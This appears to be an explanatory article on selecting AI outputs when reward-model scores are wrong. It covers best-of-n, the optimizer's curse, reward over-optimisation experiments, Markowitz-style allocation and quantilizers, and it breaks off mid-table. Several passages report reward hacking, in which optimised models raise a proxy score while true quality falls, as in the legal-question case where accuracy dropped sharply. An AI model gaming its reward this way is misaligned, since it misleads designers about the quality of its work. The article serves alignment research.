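# Portfolio allocation, quantilizers and best-of-n: choosing AI outputs when the reward estimate is wrong

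## Why does choosing the highest-scored output go wrong?

Language models and many other AI systems produce their outputs by random sampling. A chatbot asked the same question a hundred times can give a hundred different answers, and a few will usually be much better than the rest. Developers take advantage of this by generating several candidates and delivering one. They need some way to compare the candidates, but it is impractical to check by hand every time whether an answer is correct, useful, or one a careful person would approve of.

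The true reward, meaning the value the designers care about, isn't available to any selection rule. The usual substitute is the score from a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. The model is trained mostly on comparisons in which people mark which of two outputs for the same prompt they prefer. Training adjusts the function until the preferred outputs tend to score higher.

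Researchers have proposed several ways of choosing with such imperfect scores. The simplest is to deliver the candidate with the highest score. A quantilizer instead draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of the outputs that a trusted model would produce. Markowitz allocation, named after the economist Harry Markowitz for his theory of investment portfolios, spreads probability over the candidates according to their estimated value and the likely errors in those estimates. Whether either alternative is worth using depends on how inaccurate the highest score is, which depends on the kind of errors in the scores.

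Write r(y) for the true reward of an output y and s(y) for its score. The reward error e(y) is the difference between them, so

s(y) = r(y) + e(y).

A positive error makes the output look better than it is.

### Best-of-n

A model's reference policy is its probability distribution over outputs before any selection or further training. Best-of-n draws n outputs independently from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy, and a larger n means harder selection. The method requires no retraining. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites several comparisons in which best-of-n matched or outperformed more elaborate methods, and Meta used best-of-n outputs to train its Llama 2 models.

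Best-of-n defines a new policy. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, so no output is more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

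The common measure of how far the new policy has moved is the KL divergence. Take the density ratio of each output (how many times likelier it has become), take the logarithm, and average over the outputs that best-of-n returns. Many papers gave the answer as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. It comes to about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100, and each further tenfold increase in n adds roughly 2.3. The formula is close to exact when every individual output is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one, a reasonable assumption for long texts and moderate n. It can also be badly wrong. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without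 limit.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described the problem with picking the option with the highest estimate before anyone trained a reward model on human preferences. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagined three options that all have a true value of zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, yet the highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

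The effect does not depend on the normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that works for any unbiased estimates. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the error on the best option. That error averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and play no part in determining which option is best, so the winner's overestimate averages at least zero.

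Three equal options are the worst case. When true values differ, the best option is more likely to get the top estimate because it really is better. If the three true values lie one error standard deviation apart, the best option gets the top estimate 73% of the time and the overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54. (The original article printed 0.22 instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that article, traced the mistake to their simulation and left the 0.85 unchanged.) Positively correlated errors, which push all the estimates up or down together, do less harm because they do not help one option overtake another. Negatively correlated errors do more harm.

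Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is that the decision maker overestimates what the choice will bring, and that the choice itself may still be sound.

When errors are normally distributed, the score of the output chosen by best-of-n overstates its true reward on average. Suppose that true reward across the reference policy's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each score adds an independent error with the same distribution. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner of best-of-100 has an average score of 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55. Because true reward and error are normal and contribute equally to the variance in scores, an output's expected true reward is half its score. The winner's true reward therefore averages about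 1.77.

| n | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.21 |

In every row, the true reward is half the apparent reward, but it keeps rising as n grows. Anyone who took the scores at face value would be disappointed every time but would still be right to draw more samples. With a perfect reward model, the true reward at n = 100 would have been 2.51, so the noise does lower the true reward. No rule that uses only these scores can recover the loss, because the output with the highest score also has the highest expected true reward.

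### When the ranking itself is wrong

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the overestimate is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the normal case, with a prior mean μ, the corrected estimate (the posterior mean) is

μ + α(s − μ), where α = 1 / (1 + (σₑ/σᵣ)²).

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the error and σᵣ is that of the true reward. When the two are equal, α is one half, and the output with the winning score of 3.55 has a true reward of 1.77.

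Shrinkage makes the reward forecast accurate on average, but it doesn't change which output scores highest if every candidate has the same prior mean and error variance. In that case, it multiplies each score's distance from the prior mean by the same positive number, which preserves the ranking.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of outputs when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One output scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 3, and another scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Their shrinkage factors are 0.1 and 0.8, which give corrected estimates of 0.4 and 1.6, so the second output is the better choice despite having half the score.

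The pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated this situation for charitable projects in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The true effects of "grounded" and "speculative" projects came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 for grounded projects and 200 for speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects nearly doubled the average number of lives saved. The formula gives shrinkage factors of 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative estimate has to be four times as high to be worth the same. Ranking by raw estimates ignores this difference.

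Denrell and Liu made the general argument in a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. If luck amplifies some people's results much more than others', an extreme result is mainly a sign of amplified luck, and the people just below the top may have the highest expected ability. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to reach only between 40 and 45. Acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

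The same mechanism can make extra sampling harmful. Suppose true rewards are distributed as before, but the error standard deviation is 0.5 for 99 outputs in every 100 and 10 for the remaining one. The average true reward is about 1.3 for best-of-10, since most batches of ten contain no unreliable output. It rises to about 1.55 for best-of-100, then falls to about 0.23 for best-of-1,000. A batch of 1,000 contains around ten unreliable outputs, and one of them nearly always has the top score, which averages about 15. Shrinking each score by a factor based on its error standard deviation before ranking would raise the average true reward for best-of-1,000 to about 2.9, but this requires knowing which outputs have the large errors.

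So noise does not by itself make hard selection backfire. Hard selection can backfire when the size of the noise varies between outputs, as in these examples, when the noise is systematic and attached to a feature that high-scoring outputs share, or when the noise has heavy tails, so that the most extreme scores are mostly error. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated firms under repeated selection. The share of skilled firms rose steadily under normal noise, but rose and then fell under lasting long-tailed noise.

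### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on the estimated reward that the true reward levels off or falls. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Machine-learning researchers had often seen it, but measuring it properly takes more human judgements than most projects can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

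This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained a series of proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights so that its outputs score higher, and recorded the proxy and gold scores at each stage.

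The gold score went up and then came down, while the proxy score continued to climb. Two simple curves describe the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and set the gold score at d = 0 to zero. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α (unrelated to the shrinkage factor) and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score improves initially, and β measures how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at a height of α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), so a reward model with the same α and half the β allows twice the gain at twice the distance.

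Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. The pattern holds on average, but individual questions can depart from it. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with one small proxy returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the chosen answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

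Larger proxies did better, mostly because β shrank smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model five times as large gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning, a standard precaution, worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods, even though it gives clean curves within each one.

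Gao and colleagues used the same shrinkage identity as in the Gaussian case to rule out independent normal noise as the reason the gold score fell. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, the expected gold score would have to keep rising with the proxy score. They attribute the decline mainly to selection pushing outputs outside the range on which the proxy was trained. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and hard selection then finds answers far too long to be good. Because this error is systematic, collecting more samples only finds more of it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The experiment also left out the error that arises when real human labels fail to match what people want.

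### What later work changed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proof that the true reward inevitably improves and then declines for a broad class of methods that select outputs when the model is used, including best-of-n. The proof's assumptions must exclude independent normal errors, because with such errors the true reward never declines.

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They repeated the design on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

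√min(log M, K).

The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of those, and the best of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). The law explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the experiments. Adding preference data raises the ceiling on optimisation slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The law also suggests that a KL budget much larger than log M adds risk without adding gain.

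The square root of KL appears in both sets of results, but it is not a universal law. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the largest possible gain in a reward under a KL penalty is exactly the strength of the penalty times the Jeffreys divergence (the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions), and treats the square-root rule as an upper bound. For normally distributed rewards, which Aouad and colleagues assume, the exact expression reduces to the square-root rule. The same paper finds that best-of-n comes close to the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If so, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes mainly from errors in the scores, not from best-of-n optimising them poorly.

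A systematic error in the reward can quickly make a model worse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning on legal questions raised a proxy reward while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early, with accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions falling from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at that point, which fits Gao and colleagues' warning that a small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially.

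## How does Markowitz allocation work, and what does it say about AI outputs?

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, began by rejecting the rule that investors should only maximize expected return, which is the investor's version of taking the top score. Under this rule, an investor should put all the money into the security with the highest forecast return. If several securities tie for first place, any mixture of them is equally good, so diversifying is never strictly better. Markowitz thought this was reason enough to discard the rule, because diversification is common and sensible. He proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and the variance of the return as undesirable, and trade one off against the other.

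This argument assumes that diversification is sensible, which is the point in dispute for AI outputs. We can therefore use the mathematics from finance, but it doesn't show that we should diversify AI outputs.

### The optimisation problem

Suppose there are N assets. Let wᵢ be the fraction of the money in asset i, mᵢ its expected return, and Sᵢⱼ the covariance between the returns of assets i and j, which is positive when the two tend to do well or badly together. The variance of asset i is Sᵢᵢ. The portfolio's expected return is the weighted sum of the mᵢ, written w′m. Its variance is the sum of wᵢwⱼSᵢⱼ over all i and j, written w′Sw. The investor chooses weights to

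maximise w′m − (g/2) w′Sw, subject to w₁ + … + w_N = 1.

The number g is the investor's risk aversion. Markowitz worked geometrically, looking for the portfolios with the least variance for a given expected return. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (Boyd, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) describes both the version that penalises variance and one that caps it. Varying g in the first or the cap in the second produces the same trade-off between return and risk.

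At the best allocation, moving a little weight from one asset to another cannot help. A little more of asset i adds to the expected return at the rate mᵢ and costs g(Sw)ᵢ in risk, where (Sw)ᵢ is the covariance between asset i and the whole portfolio. The difference must therefore be the same number b for every asset:

mᵢ − g(Sw)ᵢ = b.

Solving for the weights gives

w = (1/g) S⁻¹(m − b1), with b = (1′S⁻¹m − g) / (1′S⁻¹1),

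where S⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The value of b comes from the requirement that the weights sum to one. When the returns are uncorrelated and asset i has variance σᵢ², the solution simplifies to

wᵢ = (mᵢ − b) / (gσᵢ²).

An asset's weight is proportional to how far its expected return exceeds the baseline b, divided by the variance of its return. A more risk-averse investor has a lower baseline and so also holds assets with lower expected returns.

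The same condition can be used to find expected returns that make given weights optimal. In *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) shows that any weights summing to one are optimal for some set of expected returns, namely those equal to a positive multiple of Sw plus a constant. Matching some Markowitz allocation is therefore little evidence that a rule for choosing AI outputs is good. It matters whether the values and covariances needed for the match are believable.

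The formula can produce negative weights. In finance these are short sales, in which the investor sells a borrowed asset and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. Markowitz excluded them, remarking that an investor who cared only about expected return would otherwise put an infinite amount into the top security. With this restriction, the assets in the portfolio still share the same value of mᵢ − g(Sw)ᵢ, and those left out have a value no higher than that. For uncorrelated returns, this means

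wᵢ = max(0, (mᵢ − b) / (gσᵢ²)),

with b adjusted so that the weights again sum to one. Correlated returns have no such simple formula, but the problem is easy for a computer. Boyd and colleagues recall that in 1963 a problem with 100 assets took 33 minutes on an IBM 7090, and that it now takes microseconds. Computing time is therefore no obstacle to using the method on a hundred candidate answers.

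### Why holding more assets lowers the variance

If N assets have independent returns with the same variance σ², a portfolio with 1/N in each has variance

N × (1/N)² × σ² = σ²/N.

Four such assets halve the standard deviation, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. This works because independent surprises partly cancel. If every pair of assets has correlation ρ instead, the variance is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N,

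which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, ten assets leave 55% of the original variance and no number of assets can remove more than half. *Markowitz Revisited* calls this limit the "law of the average covariance".

Markowitz gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. Firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time, so the number of holdings is a poor guide to a portfolio's risk.

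### From assets to outputs

For AI outputs, the assets are the candidate outputs for a prompt, and each candidate's weight is the probability that a selection rule returns it.

| Investment portfolio | Selection among AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Asset | Candidate output |
| Portfolio weight | Probability of returning the output |
| Expected return | Estimated reward |
| Covariance of returns | Covariance of reward errors |
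| Portfolio return | Policy value |
| Benchmark portfolio | Reference policy |
| Ban on short sales | Ban on negative probabilities |

The ban on short sales is optional for many investors, but a probability can never be negative.

The variance term w′Sw means something different for AI outputs than for a portfolio. An investor holds all the assets at once and receives the weighted sum of their returns, so w′Sw is the variance of what the investor receives. A selection rule returns one output, drawn at random according to the weights. The rule's policy value is its average true reward over these draws, which is the weighted sum of the true rewards. The designer estimates it by the weighted sum of the scores. The error in that estimate is the weighted sum of the reward errors and has variance w′Sw, so the term measures uncertainty about the rule's average reward.

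w′Sw does not measure how much the reward varies from one draw to the next, which includes the full uncertainty about whichever output is drawn as well as the differences between outputs. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (2025) makes the same point about bandits, problems where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The variance of the rewards the algorithm collects combines the variance within each option with extra variance from switching between options with different means. Whether a lower w′Sw benefits someone who sees only one output is a separate question.

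A reward error that raises or lowers every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change the best allocation. Because the weights sum to one, the error adds the same variance to every allocation. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, found that such shared errors can account for most of the disagreement between reward models. They trained ten models in the same way and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for the preferred answer's score but only 0.09 for its lead over the rejected answer. On chat prompts the two figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so the models disagreed much more there about which answer was better.

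### Two candidates

Suppose one candidate has a score of 2 and an error variance of 4, another has a score of 1 and an error variance of 1, and their errors are independent. The formula gives the first candidate a probability of 0.2 + 0.2/g, capped at 1.

| Risk aversion g | Baseline b | Probability of noisy candidate | Probability of reliable candidate | Estimated policy value | Standard deviation of its error |
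|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Very large | Far below 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.89 |

With a baseline of 0, dividing each candidate's value by its error variance gives 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1, so the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from each value first gives 1.5/4 = 0.375 and 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the probabilities are about 0.43 and 0.57. "In proportion to value over error variance" fully describes the rule only if the errors are independent, the baseline is stated, and no candidate would otherwise have a negative weight.

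The baseline matters more for AI outputs than for investments, because a score of zero, unlike a return of zero, usually has no particular meaning. A reward model trained on comparisons learns differences between outputs, so adding 10 to every score makes no meaningful difference. Yet it would change the ratios to 12/4 and 11/1 and lower the noisy candidate's probability from 0.33 to 0.21. The full solution avoids this problem because b also rises by 10. The units also matter, because doubling every score quadruples the error variances, and g must then be halved to keep the same allocation. A value of g that suits one reward model may therefore be far too cautious for another.

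Because probabilities must sum to one, the optimal policy depends on each output's score R minus a baseline b. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) omits this baseline and multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(R/(βσ²)), where σ² is the error variance and β is a constant. That formula is correct only if b is zero or all the error variances are equal. *Risk-Aware Alignment*, by the same researchers, subtracts a baseline explicitly.

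Whether the errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose the two candidates also share an error with a variance of 5, so that their error variances are 9 and 6. At g = 1.5, the correct probability for the noisy candidate is still one third, because the shared error is the same whichever candidate is chosen. A designer who put 9 and 6 into the formula for independent errors would get 0.44.

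In Markowitz's account, the expected returns are what the investor believes after weighing the evidence. For AI outputs, these correspond to the shrunken estimates that Smith and Winkler recommend, and S should then hold the uncertainty that remains after shrinkage. If errors and rewards are independent, shrinkage multiplies a score's distance from the prior mean and its error variance by the same factor. When the baseline equals the prior mean, the ratio of the two stays the same, and so does the allocation. For example, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, an output with a score of 4 and an error standard deviation of 3 has a ratio of 4/9 before shrinkage and 0.4/0.9 after it. With any other baseline, the raw and shrunken scores lead to different allocations.

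### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's expected return minus that of a riskless asset, divided by the standard deviation of the portfolio's return. Investors use it to compare portfolios with different levels of risk. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd, 2026) reports simulations covering 2006 to 2026 in which a version of Markowitz's method with no short sales and a limit on risk had a Sharpe ratio of 1.08, compared with 0.56 for a conventional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds.

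When short sales are allowed, or when the solution includes none, the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio is the Markowitz allocation whose baseline equals the riskless return. For AI outputs, the nearest equivalent of the riskless asset would be a fallback answer whose true reward is known. If that reward is 0 in the two-candidate example, each candidate alone has a Sharpe ratio of 1, and the mixture of 1/3 and 2/3 has a ratio of 1.41. If the errors are normal and nothing else is known about the rewards, the chance that the policy's true value is below the fallback's is 16% for either candidate alone and 8% for the mixture.

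The two candidates have equal Sharpe ratios but different weights, because the Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation and the weight formula divides by the variance. Banerjee and colleagues compare their variance-aware policy to the Sharpe ratio. The comparison is roughly right, but their formula, like the weight formula, divides reward by variance.

### Measuring risk from the reference policy

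Many fund managers are judged against a benchmark, such as a stock index. Their risk is the variance of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's. *Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (2019) gives this variance as (w − p)′S(w − p), where p is the vector of benchmark weights. For AI outputs, p is the reference policy, and the expression is the variance of the error in the estimated gain over that policy. If the errors are independent and their variances are inversely proportional to the reference probabilities, this variance is proportional to the chi-squared divergence.

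Replacing w′Sw with this expression gives

w = p + (1/g) S⁻¹(m − c1), with c = (1′S⁻¹m) / (1′S⁻¹1),

as long as no probability would be negative. For independent errors, c is the average score with each score weighted by the inverse of its error variance. The baseline no longer depends on g.

This change can make a noisy candidate the more likely choice. In the two-candidate example, c is 1.2. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either candidate, the noisy one now has a probability of 0.5 + 0.2/g, compared with 0.2 + 0.2/g before. At g = 1.5, that is 63% instead of 33%. Both rules make the same adjustment for the scores, 0.2/g, but the original rule starts from the mixture with the smallest possible error variance, while the benchmark version starts from the reference policy and changes it only as far as the evidence supports.

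The benchmark version seems more natural when a designer already has an acceptable model and wants to avoid making it worse. Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability that the new policy's true value is no higher than the reference policy's. They prove that, for normally distributed errors and small enough changes, penalising changes by the error covariance makes this probability at least as low as any other penalty of the same quadratic form does. The original version makes more sense when the designer wants a reliable estimate of how good the policy is and has no particular preference for the reference policy.

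### Greedy choice and minimum variance

When g = 0, the variance drops out and all the probability goes to the candidate with the highest estimate. This is best-of-n if the candidates are n outputs drawn from the reference policy and the estimates are their raw scores. In the two-candidate example, any g up to 0.25 gives the same result, so a little risk aversion may not change the allocation.

When g is very large, the original rule minimises the error variance regardless of the scores. If the errors are independent, each candidate's probability is then proportional to 1/σᵢ². A very cautious Markowitz allocation can therefore favour a poor output because its low score has little uncertainty. If the variances are also equal, every candidate is equally likely, so choosing among fresh samples from a model is the same as sampling once.

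Choosing g between these extremes requires a reason to dislike uncertainty about the policy value. Boyd and colleagues give one for investors. If returns are normally distributed, maximising the average return minus the penalty is equivalent to maximising the average of an exponential utility function, under which a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. A designer who cares only about average true reward, and whose estimates are correct on average given everything known, has no such reason and should set g to 0. A designer might set g higher if they fear a bad policy more than they value an equally good one, or if they suspect that the estimates contain errors that shrinkage has missed.

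### What the allocation predicts

When candidates have independent errors and two have the same score above the baseline, the one with the noisier score gets less probability. If its error variance is four times the other's, it gets a quarter of the other's probability. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a case with three possible responses in which the worst response had the least reliable score. Starting from equal probabilities, an update that ignored the variances had a 39% chance of making the policy worse. Accounting for the variances reduced that chance to 0.15%. The example favors the method because the response with the noisiest score is also the worst. If it had been the best, giving it less probability would have sacrificed some of the gain.

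Near-ties are shared. For two candidates with independent errors of equal variance σ², a lead of Δ in the score gives the leader a probability of

1/2 + Δ/(2gσ²),

up to a maximum of 1. With g and σ² both equal to 1, a lead of 0.01 gives 50.5%, where greedy choice would give 100%. The leader takes everything only once its lead reaches 1.

Markowitz allocation gives several versions of one idea about as much total probability as it would give a single version. Suppose three answers have equal scores and equal error variances, but two of them are paraphrases of each other. Treating the errors as independent would give each answer a third of the probability, so the paraphrased idea would get two thirds. If the paraphrases' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the allocation gives each paraphrase about 26% and the other answer 49%. As the correlation approaches 1, the split approaches 25%, 25% and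 50%. The same effect appears in Markowitz's railway example, and a designer who knows only the separate error variances can't account for it.

Strong correlation also changes how the paraphrases split their half. If one scores 0.01 higher than the other, with g and σ² again equal to 1, a correlation of 0.9 gives the higher-scoring one about 31% and the other about 21%. At 0.99, the higher-scoring one gets the pair's whole share. Nearly identical errors cancel when the two scores are compared, so even a tiny lead is good evidence that one is better. The split between close variants therefore depends heavily on the exact correlation, which is hard to estimate.

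## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

The only fact a quantilizer needs about the errors is their average size when outputs come straight from the reference policy, whereas Markowitz allocation needs an error variance for every candidate and a correlation for every pair. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has the sole objective of making money on the stock market and might cause a crash in doing so. Taylor wanted a rule that could use such an incomplete objective without pursuing it to extremes.

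### The sampling rule

Let p(y) be the probability that the reference policy produces output y. A q-quantilizer takes outputs from the highest score down until their combined probability reaches q, then samples from them in proportion to p(y). Each output above the cut-off becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, an output that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and the rest get none.

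Suppose a model produces outputs A, B, C and D, in descending order of score, with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60. A 0.2-quantilizer returns A with probability 0.25, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.25, and it never returns D. Setting q = 1 reproduces the reference policy, and any q of 0.05 or less always returns A.

Nobody can list every text a language model might write, so the designer works with samples. One method is to draw n outputs, score them, and return one of the m highest-scoring at random, with m/n = q. This only approximates sampling from the top fraction q, but the same limit on probabilities applies. Each draw is y with probability p(y), and the method returns any particular draw with probability at most 1/m, so it returns y with probability at most n·p(y)/m, or p(y)/q. With m = 1, the method is best-of-n. The limit for best-of-100 is therefore the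 same as for a 0.01-quantilizer, and any guarantee that depends only on that limit holds for both.

Another method is to estimate the cut-off score beforehand from a large sample, then draw until an output exceeds it. This takes 1/q draws on average. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems right for an AI acting freely in the world, but choosing among a language model's answers is easier because the reference policy and the scores already exist.

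### The bound on hidden costs

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the reward error e(y) is never negative, so a score may overstate the true reward but never understate it. The error is then a hidden cost. Let k be its average under the reference policy and Q(y) the probability that the quantilizer returns y. Since Q(y) is at most p(y)/q,

Σ Q(y)e(y) ≤ Σ (p(y)/q)e(y) = k/q.

The inequality requires e(y) to be non-negative, because otherwise a larger probability could lower the sum. It implies that the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average score minus k/q. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the average hidden cost of the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

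*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell whether any particular apple is safe. But the guarantee weakens quickly as q falls. If one in a thousand of a model's answers contains a dangerous mistake, up to 10% of a 0.01-quantilizer's answers could contain one. The share reaches 10% if all the dangerous answers score in the top 1%. At q = 0.001, every answer could be dangerous.

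Real reward models also underrate some outputs. Taylor's 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* allows for this by limiting the average size of the error, whatever its sign. If the absolute error averages at most k under the reference policy, the same argument shows that it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer, so the scores overstate the quantilizer's true reward by at most k/q on average.

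### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

If a selection rule raises some output's probability by a factor of t, it cannot guarantee an average hidden cost below tk, where k is the average under the reference policy. This is because the whole hidden cost could fall on that output, y, and equal k/p(y), where p(y) is the output's probability under the reference policy. The average would then be k under the reference policy and tk under the rule. The quantilizer raises no output's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so it guarantees an average hidden cost of at most k/q, which matches this limit for t = 1/q. A rule that sometimes returns outputs the reference policy never produces has no guarantee, because the hidden cost of those outputs could be anything.

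The quantilizer also achieves the highest average score of any rule that obeys the same cap. Any other such rule gives some probability to a lower-scoring output while a higher-scoring one is still below its maximum. Moving probability to the higher-scoring output raises the average without breaking the cap, and repeating this eventually produces the quantilizer. Best-of-n obeys the cap but scores lower on average because it leaves some high-scoring outputs below their maximum probability. With normally distributed scores, the winner of best-of-100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a quantilizer that samples from the top 1%.

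A designer who knows only k and wants the highest guaranteed true reward should therefore use a quantilizer with some value of q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this to methods that mix imitating people with maximising a reward. If there are so many possible actions that each has a negligible probability, a method that settles on a single action has no guarantee, however much weight it gives to imitation. A KL penalty has a related weakness, since it limits only an average and can still allow a few outputs to become vastly more likely.

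This optimality depends on assuming the worst case. An adversary who knew the selection rule would put all the hidden cost on one output, but a reward model's mistakes may be spread more evenly. Almost any penalty on departing from the reference policy, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some set of possible errors. The case for quantilizing is therefore only as strong as the reasons to believe that k is small and that nothing more is known about where the errors lie.

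### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey asked what happens when the hidden term can be a gain as well as a loss. A robust reward problem has four parts: a set of actions, an explicit reward that the system can observe, a set of possible implicit rewards that it cannot observe, and a distribution of human demonstrations. The true reward is the explicit reward plus the implicit reward. The explicit reward corresponds to the score s, the implicit reward to −e, and the demonstrations to the reference policy.

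Carey calls the demonstrations k-adequate if the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. A teacher may leave something out of the instructions, as long as the demonstrations get it right. Carey judges each strategy by its lowest possible average true reward across all implicit rewards that meet this condition. The best strategy depends on the values the implicit reward can take.

| Possible hidden term | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true reward |
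|---|---|---|
| Losses only | Quantilizing | Average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q |
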